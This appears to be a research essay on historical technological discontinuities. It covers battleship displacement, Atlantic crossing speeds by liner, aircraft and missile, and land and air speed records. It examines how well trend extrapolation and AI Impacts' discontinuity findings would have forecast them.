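Several navies were already moving toward battleships with more heavy guns before *Dreadnought*. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns in 1903. Japan began building *Satsuma* to a similar plan five months before work formally started on *Dreadnought*, but a shortage of guns left *Satsuma* with only four of the twelve planned. American designers were working on a ship with eight. The Royal Navy itself made the change in steps. The battleships before *Lord Nelson* had added four 9.2-inch guns to the usual 6-inch ones, and *Lord Nelson* replaced all the 6-inch guns with 9.2-inch ones.

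Charles Parsons invented his steam turbine in 1884 and demonstrated a turbine-powered yacht at 34 knots in 1897. The navy tried turbines in two destroyers before putting them in a battleship, where they saved about 1,100 tons compared with piston engines of the kind in *Lord Nelson*.

Christiano's claim that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first therefore fits this case well. But *Lord Nelson* had far less effect on other navies than *Dreadnought* did, despite being close to it in size and cost. This fits Yudkowsky's objection that a precursor's effects need not be proportional to how closely it resembles the later version.

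### Did it make older battleships obsolete?

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, claimed that *Dreadnought* instantly made every earlier battleship obsolete. Some historians agree. Larrie Ferreiro, reviewing *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*, writes that it "instantly put paid to all previous battleships". Abbatiello reaches the same conclusion, but also notes that critics have blamed Fisher for throwing away Britain's large lead in older ships. Admiral Tirpitz, who was building up the German fleet, at first saw a great opportunity, because both countries would start the new race from nothing.

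In his Navy General Board article, Wright attributes much of this reputation to Fisher's talent for publicity. Some people in the Admiralty wanted more ships like *Lord Nelson*, and in 1908 and 1909 its planners still thought the newer pre-dreadnoughts were effective in many circumstances. During the First World War, the navy judged that *Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon* together could handle *Goeben*, a modern German battlecruiser. Wright accepts that the turbines were a radical and risky step, but he thinks the more decisive jump in power came a few years later with *Orion*. Its broadside weighed about 12,500 pounds, 47% more than the 8,500 pounds of the ship before it.

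Historians have also changed their minds about what Fisher was trying to do. In a 2021 article, Wright traces the older account largely to the American historian Arthur Marder, who saw *Dreadnought* as central to Fisher's plans but lacked access to many government papers. From the 1970s, other historians argued that Fisher wanted to replace battleships with battlecruisers, which had heavy guns but gave up armour for speed.

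In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, published in 2010, Angus Ross accepts much of this and argues that *Dreadnought* was a stepping stone to the battlecruiser. Fisher could use it to prove that turbines and a single size of gun worked, and he could build it quickly because it was in a naval dockyard he knew well. But the first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, two years after *Dreadnought*, and by then the navy had committed itself to more battleships. On this account, the design that set the trend for the next thirty-five years won partly because it was finished first.

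John Brooks's *Dreadnought: Blunder or Stroke of Genius?* (2007) contrasts Fisher's policy with Britain's usual practice of waiting for a rival to innovate and then responding. In Ross's summary, Brooks argues that Britain could safely have built improved pre-dreadnoughts for a while longer, which would have delayed the race with Germany. Ross replies that such ships made little sense once Britain had ordered the faster battlecruisers, which would have exposed their slowness just as *Dreadnought* did.

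The disagreement is partly about the word "obsolete". The major navies switched their new orders to dreadnoughts within a few years, so the old design was obsolete for new ships. The existing ships were still useful, and *Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon* spent much of the war bombarding forts and guarding the exit from the Dardanelles. *Dreadnought* also aged quickly, and in July 1916 the navy moved it to a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts defending the Thames.

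### From Dreadnought to Yamato

Displacement grew much faster after *Dreadnought*, although the ship itself was not a large jump. The next table gives the weight of six ships when fully loaded with fuel and ammunition. They are a sample rather than a complete series of records.

| Entered service | Ship | Country | Full-load displacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | *Dreadnought* | Britain | 20,730 |
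| 1912 | *Kaiser* | Germany | about 26,600 |
| 1927 | *Nelson* | Britain | 37,780 |
| 1941 | *North Carolina* | United States | 44,800 |
| 1941 | *Yamato* | Japan | about 71,700 |
| 1946 | *Vanguard* | Britain | about 51,400 |

From *Dreadnought* to *Yamato*, the average growth rate was:

ln(71,700 / 20,730) / 35 years = 3.5% a year

At that rate displacement doubles about every 20 years. The growth rate is roughly three times what it was from *Warrior* to *Lord Nelson*. A forecaster in 1906 who extended the earlier trend would have expected a battleship of about 31,000 tons in 1941, less than half the size of *Yamato*.

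A forecaster in 1927 would have done much better by fitting an exponential curve through *Dreadnought* and *Nelson*, which grows by 2.9% a year and reaches about 56,000 tons in 1941. *Yamato* was about eight years ahead of that curve and *North Carolina* about eight years behind it. Politics caused much of the difference in size between the two ships.

### The Washington treaty

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent another naval arms race like the one before the First World War. They agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons and to fit no gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and generally allowed new ones only to replace ships that had served for 20 years. The 35,000-ton limit applied to "standard" displacement, which leaves out fuel, so a ship at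 the limit weighed considerably more at sea.

Britain and the United States both abandoned battleships they had been planning. *Nelson*, designed to fit the treaty, had a standard displacement of 33,300 tons. Fourteen years later, *North Carolina* had one of 36,600 tons, slightly over the old limit, so displacement grew by only 0.7% a year. Engineers could have built much bigger ships in those years, but their governments had agreed to limit their size.

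A second treaty extended the restrictions in 1930, but the system broke down soon afterwards. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty that year without Japan. In November 1937, Japan laid down *Yamato*, with a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons. The three signatories responded in 1938 by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons.

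*Yamato* was mostly a return to the earlier trend, although on a graph of the largest battleship it looks like a sudden leap in what shipbuilders could do. It exceeded the 1927 forecast by about 27%. The treaty had limited the size of battleships for fifteen years, but countries still had reasons to want bigger ones. A forecaster who mistook the slow growth under the treaty for a technical limit would have been badly wrong as soon as one country left.

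### The aircraft carrier

The treaty also helped the aircraft carrier, which eventually replaced the battleship. It barred the United States from finishing a group of large battlecruisers already under construction, so the country converted two of them, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers. They entered service in 1927, the same year as *Nelson*. Each carried about 90 aircraft and could make more than 34 knots, compared with 23 for *Nelson*.

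Navies had built battleships to sink the enemy's most powerful ships and so control the sea. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged the American battleships at Pearl Harbor, and three days later land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* in the open sea. *Yamato* entered service the following week. In May 1942, American and Japanese carriers fought in the Coral Sea without the opposing ships coming within sight of each other. Carrier aircraft sank *Yamato*'s sister ship *Musashi* in October 1944 and *Yamato* itself in April 1945. Britain finished its last battleship, *Vanguard*, in 1946.

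Carriers could attack from much farther away than battleships. *Dreadnought*'s guns could eventually reach about 9 nautical miles and *Yamato*'s about 23, an increase of roughly 2.5% a year. The Japanese carriers launched their aircraft more than 200 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor. If gun range had kept growing at the same rate, it would have taken more than 80 more years to reach that distance. This figure overstates how sudden the change was, because carriers had been in service for two decades and their aircraft had become faster, longer-ranged and better armed throughout. Aircraft also had to be able to sink a battleship once they reached it, which the early ones could rarely do.

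In a 1904 paper that Ross quotes, Fisher argued that the battleship had made sense only while nothing but another battleship could sink it, and that torpedo boats and submarines had ended this. He was early, as 58 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers fought twelve years later at Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War. But he was right about the danger from torpedoes, which later did much of the damage to *Prince of Wales* and *Yamato*, although they were dropped by aircraft.

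A forecaster in 1927 could have predicted the size of the largest battleships of 1941 to within about 25% by fitting an exponential curve to the sizes of two ships. But the curve would not have shown that those battleships were about to lose their main purpose. To anticipate that, the forecaster would have needed separate data on how far aircraft could fly and how heavy a torpedo or bomb they could carry, and nothing in the battleship data would have suggested looking for it.

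## Crossing the Atlantic by ship, aircraft and missile

Steamships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing from 1838 until 1919, and each record holder was only slightly faster than the last. Then two British airmen flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In 1957 a Soviet missile raised the speed at which a weapon could cross from hundreds of knots to thousands. Aircraft and rockets had been getting faster for years before they set these records, but they could not yet fly far enough to cross the ocean.

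### Eighty years of faster liners

Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the liner in regular service with the highest average speed across the Atlantic. In April 1838 the *Sirius* steamed from Ireland to New York at 8.03 knots (one knot is about 1.15 miles per hour). In September 1909 the *Mauretania* averaged 26.06 knots and crossed in under four and a half days. Counting these two voyages, liners set the westbound record fifty times between 1838 and 1909, and none beat the previous record by much more than 10%.

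AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) finds that only one liner, *Oregon* in 1884, was as much as ten years ahead of the trend. Its builder had fitted the most powerful engines the hull could hold. It burned too much coal to make money, and its owners soon fell behind on their payments to the shipyard. White Star stopped competing on speed around 1902 because its passengers preferred comfort, even if it meant an extra day at sea. *Mauretania* and its sister ship *Lusitania* were so expensive that they needed a government loan of £2.5 million and a yearly subsidy. No liner beat *Mauretania*'s record for twenty years.

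The same study measures a jump of 1,465 years much earlier, when Columbus crossed faster on his second voyage than on his first. It attributes this mostly to chance and experience, and to Columbus knowing where he was going. Liner crossings were recorded far more often, so a jump from those records is more meaningful.

### Alcock and Brown

John Alcock and Arthur Brown took off from Newfoundland on 14 June 1919 and landed in an Irish bog just under 16 hours later. Their aircraft was a Vickers Vimy, a bomber designed for the First World War, with extra fuel tanks in place of its bomb racks. AI Impacts puts its average speed at 106 knots and the jump at 351 years. A straight line from *Britannia*, a steamship that averaged 10.98 knots eastbound in 1841, to *Mauretania* gives almost the same result:

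growth = (26.06 − 10.98) / 68 years = 0.222 knots a year

size in years = (106 − 26.06) / 0.222 − 10 = about 350

An exponential curve through the same two ships grows by 1.27% a year, and measured against it the jump is about 100 years, at the boundary between moderate and large. As with the *Great Eastern*, the size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of curve, but on either curve the flight is far outside the liners' pattern of small gains.

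The 1919 flight was much less of a jump in passenger service. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and uses this flight as an example. Engineers modifying a bomber to cross the ocean had to put range ahead of almost everything else, including carrying capacity. The Vimy carried two men in an open cockpit and fewer than 200 letters over the shortest reasonable route, and it was damaged on landing. Liners went on carrying passengers for decades and were still setting Blue Riband records in 1952. AI Impacts' series jumps in 1919 because it counts any crossing that a living person made or could have made, while a series limited to regular passenger service would not jump that year.

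### How a range threshold produced the jump

Aircraft had been flying since 1903, and they did not change fundamentally in 1919. Grace attributes the jump to their range. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of *Mauretania* in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even this comparison favors the Flyer, because it sets the aircraft's top speed against the ship's average over thousands of miles.

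The first aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, but a nonstop Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* notes that there are few places to stop on the way. So an aircraft with half the necessary range was of little use for beating a liner, however fast it flew.

| Year | Longest nonstop flight (miles) | Aircraft speed (mph) | Liner record (mph) |
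|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | under 1 | 30 | 27 |
| 1905 | 24 | 38 | 27 |
| 1909 | 146 | 48 | 30 |
| 1913 | 590 | 74 | 30 |
| 1914 | 1,056 | 65 | 30 |
| 1919 | 1,890 | about 120 | 30 |

The aircraft speeds up to 1909 are top speeds or speed records, sometimes from a different machine than the one that flew farthest. The last three speeds are averages over the long flight. By 1914 aircraft could fly more than a thousand miles at twice the speed of the best liner, but the Atlantic record had not changed since 1909. Once aircraft had enough range to cross the ocean, the record jumped in a single day to reflect sixteen years of gains in speed.

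Without the threshold, aircraft would have overtaken liners sometime before the First World War, when their speeds were about equal. The record would then have risen faster, without a jump, and still reached about 106 knots in 1919. The threshold delayed this faster growth, so the missed growth appeared all at once as a discontinuity.

A threshold has this effect only if the new technology is already well ahead of the old one when it crosses the threshold. Steamships also needed enough range to cross the Atlantic, and in 1838 they could barely do it. *Sirius* ran low on coal that year and had to burn spare timber to finish its voyage. But steamships were then not much faster than the best sailing ships, so steam overtook sail without a jump comparable to the one in 1919. A sailing packet had crossed eastward in just under 16 days in 1830, and the steamship *Great Western* took about 14 days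 and 16 hours on its first eastbound crossing in 1838.

Replacing wind with steam and replacing ships with aircraft were both fundamental changes in technology, but only aircraft produced a large jump in crossing speed, because the two technologies differed in range and speed when they were first used to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts says the 1919 flight supports the idea that discontinuities tend to come from more fundamental changes in technology, but that idea doesn't explain why steam produced no large jump.

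The electric telegraph fits the same pattern. It was already carrying messages quickly on land when the fastest way to send one across the Atlantic was still a ship, which took more than a week. According to AI Impacts, the first working cable, laid in 1858, gave a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of a 140-character message. But it was very slow by later standards, taking 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The cable failed after a few weeks, and the next working one came in 1866.

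### The intercontinental missile

Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was on a crewed ship or aircraft, so the records for weapons and passengers were the same. That changed with the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which was designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

Grace dates the Soviet missile to 1958 in her list of discontinuities but to August 1957 in her description of it. The first successful test was in 1957, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* also gives that year. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, says the Soviet Union declared the missile operational in 1959, so 1958 matches neither date. The missile did not have to cross the Atlantic in the test to count, because AI Impacts records the fastest system that could have delivered a weapon across it.

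A slow aircraft can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile cannot do this, because its engines burn for only the first part of the flight and it then coasts like a thrown stone. Its range therefore depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the range is the square of the speed divided by g, the acceleration due to gravity. For a crossing of 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres:

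launch speed = √(9.81 × 2,575,000) = about 5,030 metres a second, or 9,800 knots

speed over the ground = launch speed × cos 45° = about 6,900 knots

Grace gives the minimum speed as about 7,000 knots, which matches the speed over the ground. The R-7 was designed to fly much farther than the minimum distance, and AI Impacts estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, with considerable uncertainty.

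AI Impacts estimates that the missile was about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. It calculates that a missile less than 100 years ahead would have flown slower than 2,314 knots and fallen into the sea after less than 300 kilometres. These figures imply that the earlier record had been rising in a straight line by about 19 knots a year. An exponential curve through the aircraft records of 1919 and 1945 grows by 3.8% a year and reduces the jump to about 80 years. Both curves are reasonable, so whether the missile is a large or a moderate discontinuity again depends on which one is used.

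Grace estimates that the R-7 cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A 14-hour flight implies a speed of about 290 knots, roughly that of the Lockheed Constellation, an airliner that set the record in 1945. By 1957 jet bombers could cruise at around 450 knots and cover the distance in about nine hours, so the improvement was probably smaller, though still more than twentyfold.

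These times leave out preparation. New Space Economy says it took up to 20 hours to get an R-7 ready for launch. If so, a bomber that was ready to leave could have arrived before a missile whose crew had just started preparing it. The R-7 flew much faster than a bomber, but it reduced the total time from order to arrival by far less, if at all.

### Could anyone have predicted the jumps?

Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump in crossing speed. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a rocket with enough range to cross the ocean had to be much faster than any aircraft of the time. She adds that the jump was not inevitable, because aircraft could have reached the same speeds before the first missile crossed if they had improved as quickly as rockets.

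Aircraft distance records offer a first test of the argument against information people had beforehand. Pilots competed for these records publicly, so anyone could have plotted them. Between December 1909 and February 1914, the longest flight grew from 146 miles to 1,056, doubling about every 18 months. Anyone extending this trend would have expected a 1,600-mile flight around the end of 1914 and a 1,890-mile flight, the distance Alcock and Brown covered, by the spring of 1915.

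Some people expected a crossing. The *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 in April 1913 for a transatlantic flight completed within 72 hours, and the American businessman Rodman Wanamaker ordered two flying boats to attempt it. The war stopped the competition. If somebody had crossed early in 1915 at the average speed of the 1,056-mile flight, about 56 knots, the jump would have equaled about 130 years of progress on the straight-line trend instead of 351. Our forecaster would have been right that a jump was coming, but would have expected it about four years too early and underestimated the speed by nearly half.

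If Alcock and Brown had failed, somebody else would probably have crossed nonstop soon afterwards, because aircraft in general had reached the necessary range. In May 1919 another British team tried to cross nonstop and came down in the sea when its engine overheated. An American flying boat crossed in stages the same month, and a third British team was preparing its aircraft in Newfoundland when Alcock and Brown left.

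Data on rockets were much scarcer. Germany's V-2 reached a height of 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 kilometres in 1944. Under the simplified physics above, a rocket that can rise 175 kilometres straight up can travel about 350 kilometres when launched at 45 degrees. Its speed over the ground would be about 2,500 knots, nearly nine times that of the Constellation. So by the end of the Second World War, rockets were already far faster than aircraft and lacked only the range to cross the Atlantic. Anyone with these figures could work out that the first missile to cross the ocean would bring an enormous jump in speed, and could estimate its minimum speed without extending any trend.

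The date was much harder to predict. The two heights came from the same type of rocket, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Extrapolating from them gives a doubling of range about every two years, which would have put the shortest ocean crossing within reach around 1950, seven years too early. Later progress was largely secret, particularly in the Soviet Union. According to RussianSpaceWeb's chronology, the Soviet government began a large missile programme in May 1946, a month after an American company started the project that led to the Atlas ICBM. Governments were working on long-range missiles eleven years before the R-7 flew, but an outside forecaster could not have tracked their progress.

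Grace's claim therefore holds up well on whether a jump occurs and roughly how large it is, but less well on when it occurs. It also requires the observer to know which rival technology to watch and which threshold matters, which Yudkowsky warned is difficult.

The method can also produce false alarms. In 1957 a forecaster might have reasoned that passengers would soon cross the Atlantic at the speed of missiles, since rockets now had the speed and range. Rockets did soon carry people over the ocean, starting with Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, but they never became a way to travel from Europe to America, because passenger travel also had to meet thresholds of cost and safety.

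### Passenger speed after Concorde

Aircraft kept raising the passenger speed record after 1919, much faster than ships had. Korzekwa estimates that average crossing speed took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 years under steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. AI Impacts finds another four moderate discontinuities: the Focke-Wulf Condor in 1938 (174 knots, 19 years), the Constellation in 1945 (288 knots, 25 years), the supersonic airliner Concorde in 1973 (1,035 knots, 19 years) and the SR-71, an American spy plane, in 1974 (1,569 knots, 21 years).

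The figure for Concorde is somewhat uncertain because AI Impacts found no records for the fifteen years before it. A conventional airliner of a type dating from 1965 set a subsonic record in 1979, so an earlier flight might have matched it without entering the data. Even so, Concorde would still be about twenty years ahead. AI Impacts thinks people made less effort to set Atlantic records in this period than in the days of the liners, which it takes as weak evidence that jumps are more likely in measures that get less attention. The 1919 flight does not fit that idea very well, since several teams were competing for a large prize.

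Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only a small number flew. Bowen and Rodrigue, who study the geography of transport, describe it as a commercial failure and note that other commercial jets have not become much faster since the late 1950s. A Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, killing all 109 on board and four people on the ground. AOPA's *Last flight of the Concorde* attributes the fleet's retirement in November 2003 partly to the crash and partly to lower demand for air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

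The fastest crossing an ordinary passenger could buy then slowed from a little over three hours to about seven. A series of records cannot show this decline. On AI Impacts' graph, passenger speed ends at the 1974 record set by the SR-71, which never sold seats to the public.

Engineers could still build supersonic airliners, and the American company Boom Supersonic plans one called Overture. But *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, argues that most travellers would rather take a cheap seven-hour flight than pay twice as much for a three-hour one. White Star made a similar judgement about its passengers in 1902.

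## Speed records and the forecasts drawn from them

Airlines gave up supersonic flight because too few passengers would pay for it. Designers of record-breaking cars and aircraft didn't need paying passengers, so their records show more directly how fast engineers could make a machine go. People also based some very bold forecasts on these records.

### Jet cars and the land speed record

The table gives a selection of land speed records, mostly averages over a measured mile.

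| Date | Car | Speed (mph) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1898 | Jeantaud | 39.2 | electric motor |
| September 1947 | Railton | 394.2 | piston engines |
| September 1963 | *Spirit of America* | 407.4 | jet |
| November 1965 | *Spirit of America Sonic 1* | 600.6 | jet |
| October 1970 | *Blue Flame* | 622.4 | rocket |
| October 1983 | *Thrust2* | 633.5 | jet |
| October 1997 | *ThrustSSC* | 763.0 | two jets |

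The first jet car to beat the record was only 13 mph faster than a piston-engined car from sixteen years earlier. Officials did not accept its record at first because it had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. Lobner's *Farewell, Craig Breedlove!* describes the intense duel that followed between two American drivers, Craig Breedlove and Art Arfons. By November 1965 Breedlove had become the first driver to set records above 400, 500 and 600 mph.

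AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years if one straight line represents the whole history. From 1898 to 1947 the record rose by about 7.3 mph a year. At that rate, the 193 mph gained between September 1963 and November 1965 would have taken 26 years. A single run that made the whole gain would have been 24 years ahead of the trend. But Breedlove and Arfons kept beating each other by smaller margins, and the test for a discontinuity compares each record only with the one before it. Competition split a possible jump into a series of smaller gains, much as Christiano would expect, though they came in very quick succession.

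When AI Impacts splits the history of land speed records into several straight lines, it finds four moderate discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Two came from early jet cars and two from *ThrustSSC*, which set two records within three weeks. Grace thinks the changes in the rate of progress matter more than the jumps. The rate rose from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car to 164 mph a year just after it.

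That faster rate soon ended. If it had continued, cars would have passed 1,400 mph by October 1970, when *Blue Flame* actually reached 622. From 1965 to 1997 the record rose by 5 mph a year, more slowly than in the first half of the century. Anyone who treated the duel as the start of a lasting trend would have been wrong within a year or two.

### The Fairey Delta 2

Official airspeed records also show one period of very fast growth. This table again gives only a selection.

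| Date | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | 26 | piston |
| February 1920 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | 171 | piston |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 469 | piston |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 606 | jet |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 | jet |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 | jet |
| December 1959 | F-106 Delta Dart | 1,526 | jet |
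| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 | jet |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 | jet |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956 by the Fairey Delta 2. Grace lists it among only five events that caused moderate robust discontinuities. The calculation assumes linear growth, starting from the Wright brothers' first flight at 6.8 mph over the ground:

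growth = (822.1 − 6.8) / 52 years = 15.7 mph a year

size in years = (1,132 − 822.1) / 15.7 − 1 = about 19

The size of the jump depends on assuming a linear trend. Fitting an exponential curve instead reduces it to about four years if the fit begins in 1906, seven if it begins in 1920, and just under ten if it begins in 1945. None of these would count as a discontinuity.

The Fairey Delta 2's speed was almost exactly on the pre-war trend. The record grew by 5.25% a year from February 1920 to April 1939, and extending that curve to March 1956 gives 1,138 mph. The aircraft reached 1,132 mph. The match is partly luck, since starting the fit from the last record of 1920 instead of the first gives 1,054 mph. With either starting point, the unusual period was the slow years before the flight, which had left the official record well behind the pre-war curve by 1955. The Fairey Delta 2 made up the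 difference in one flight.

The rules for official records also made the jump larger. AI Impacts used only these records, which it understood to cover crewed aircraft that could take off under their own power. That excluded American rocket planes launched from bombers, which were already faster. The Bell X-1 flew at 891 mph in November 1947, and in November 1953 Scott Crossfield flew another rocket plane at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, or about 1,300 mph at his altitude. The Fairey Delta 2 would not have set a record in a list of all crewed aircraft.

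The previous record holder was a fighter, while the Fairey Delta 2, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, came from a supersonic research programme that Britain began because it was trailing far behind. An American fighter took the record 21 months later.

The jump did come at the start of a period of faster growth. AI Impacts reports that the record rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The second figure includes the jump. Without it, the record rose by about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the earlier rate.

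### Why the records stopped rising

The SR-71 set the standing airspeed record on 28 July 1976. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, an entry from the international body that certifies aviation records, gives the speed as 3,529.56 km/h and notes that later rule changes retired the record's category. FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) reports that the record still stood after forty years, and no jet aircraft has officially beaten it in the ten years since.

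Progress in jet speed had nearly stopped well before 1976. The SR-71's record that year was only 6% faster than the one the YF-12A had set eleven years earlier, and both aircraft were derived from the Lockheed A-12. The SR-71, which first flew in 1964, still holds the official speed record for jets.

One physical obstacle is heat. Air that an aircraft brings to rest against its nose heats up roughly according to this formula:

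temperature = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude the outside air is about −56 °C. At Mach 2 the air at the nose reaches about 117 °C. At Mach 3.3, the SR-71's record speed, it reaches about 415 °C. At twice that speed it would reach about 1,800 °C, above the melting point of titanium, the SR-71's main material.

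Heat makes fast aircraft expensive but does not set an absolute limit on their speed. In 1967 a pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 4,519 mph, though it was launched from a bomber and its engine could run for only a couple of minutes. An uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004. Engineers could exceed the SR-71's speed, but air forces had less reason to pay for a crewed jet that did so. Missiles already delivered weapons faster than any aircraft, and satellites could photograph a country without risking a pilot.

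Air resistance is the main obstacle to higher speeds on land. It grows with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it grows roughly with the cube. A car shaped like *ThrustSSC* would need about 2.25 times as much power to go from 763 to 1,000 mph, before allowing for the shock waves that form around the speed of sound. Its wheels would also have to spin faster without flying apart, and its driver would need a longer flat surface to stop on.

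Nobody sells a product that needs such a car. Baime (2024), in *History's Fastest Humans on Wheels*, describes record attempts as raising money, building a team and risking lives for bragging rights. *ThrustSSC*'s driver, Andy Green, still held the record when Baime's article was updated in September 2025. Wheel-driven cars have improved even less. The fastest reached 463 mph in 2018, only 17% more than the 1947 record.

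### Extending the airspeed curve from 1960

Suppose that a forecaster at the beginning of 1960 had fitted curves to the previous forty years of official airspeed records. From 171 mph in February 1920 to 1,525.9 mph in December 1959, the growth rates are:

exponential: ln(1,525.9 / 171) / 39.9 years = 5.5% a year

linear: (1,525.9 − 171) / 39.9 years = 34 mph a year

The next table compares forecasts from these two curves with the actual record.

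| Date | Exponential forecast (mph) | Linear forecast (mph) | Actual record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1965 | 2,050 | 1,709 | 2,070 |
| July 1976 | 3,801 | 2,091 | 2,193 |
| October 2026 | about 60,000 | 3,797 | 2,193 |

The exponential forecast was 1% too low after five years and 73% too high after seventeen. Its forecast for today is about 60,000 mph, which is about 27 times the actual record and more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Ending the fit in 1955, before the Fairey Delta 2, reduces the forecast for today to about 19,000 mph, still nearly nine times the actual record.

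A linear forecast was more accurate in the long run, but only by coincidence. It was 17% too low in 1965 and 5% too low in 1976, and it crossed the actual record only because the record first rose faster than the line and then stopped rising. A forecaster who compared both curves with the record in 1965 would have had good reason to prefer the exponential.

The exponential had also held in a harder case, the switch from propellers to jets. In April 1939, someone extending the curve from 1920 would have predicted about 1,390 mph for the end of 1959, 9% below the actual record. An engineer could have objected that propeller aircraft were close to their limit, and would have been right, since no piston-engined aircraft beat the 1939 record until 1969. But the overall record kept rising because jets replaced them. In 1965, the same objection about jets would have been right, and would have applied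 to the overall record too, because no faster kind of aircraft replaced jets in official competition.

A forecaster could not have worked out from past airspeeds which of these two cases applied. In 1939, several countries were already developing jet engines, so there was evidence of a successor, although much of it was secret. In 1965, the obvious successor was the rocket, which had already carried people into orbit. Speed kept growing after that only if spacecraft count as aircraft.

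### Stine's forecast of infinite speed

In an essay of May 1961, reprinted in part as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the American rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speed of human travel from walking and horses through ships, trains and aircraft to space rockets. He noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off, while the next kind raised the overall record.

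Stine then extended the overall curve, which bent upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and warned that even this might be too conservative. He admitted he had no idea how it would happen, but inferred from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must come within about twenty years.

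In November 1981 the space shuttle *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere at 17,540 mph, roughly Gagarin's orbital speed twenty years earlier. Between those flights, the Apollo crews had reached about 25,000 mph. Stine had expected speeds close to that soon, but the breakthrough after rockets never came. By 1982, the year his curve reached infinity, the human speed record had not risen since the Apollo flights. The hyperbola fitted to the Royal Navy's tonnages had failed in much the same way, as ships had not grown without limit by the date it gave.

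Stine found the same shape in nearly every trend he examined. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. In *PREDICTION*, a post to an internet mailing list, Sullivan (1996) called the speed forecast deeply flawed but thought Stine might be more right than wrong in overall outline. The writer Damien Broderick (1996) reported in *Re: PREDICTION* that when he asked Stine about his forecasts, Stine stood by them and replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

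Stine's confidence is easier to understand alongside other forecasts of the period. The introduction to Stine's essay includes several made around the time of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957.

| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First space station | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
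| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970 to 1980 | – | 1990s |
| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | 1961 | 1970 | 1967 to 1969 |
| Actual date | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

Levitt directed a planetarium, and *Look* based its dates on pooled expert opinion. In 1958 both expected the Moon landing two or three decades too late, and even Stine's date for the first person in orbit was six years too late. *Look*'s second timetable, also based on expert opinion, was almost exactly right, although by 1961 someone who had watched the earlier forecasts fail might well have decided to trust the steepest curve available instead. In the two years between the timetables, experts had seen large space programmes begin, which was better evidence about the next decade than a graph going back to horses.

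### The Air Force curve of 1953

Stine also wrote that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that vehicles would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when Sputnik launched. He published this account eight years after the supposed forecast and cited no document, so it is weak evidence that anyone made the forecast.

The forecast is at least possible. Stine dated the first flight at Mach 1 to 1947 and the first at Mach 2 to 1952. An exponential curve through those two points doubles every five years and reaches orbital speed, about 17,500 mph, around 1971. On the simplest hyperbola, 1 divided by the speed falls by the same amount every year:

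1947: 1 / Mach 1 = 1

1952: 1 / Mach 2 = 0.5

1957: 0, which means infinite speed

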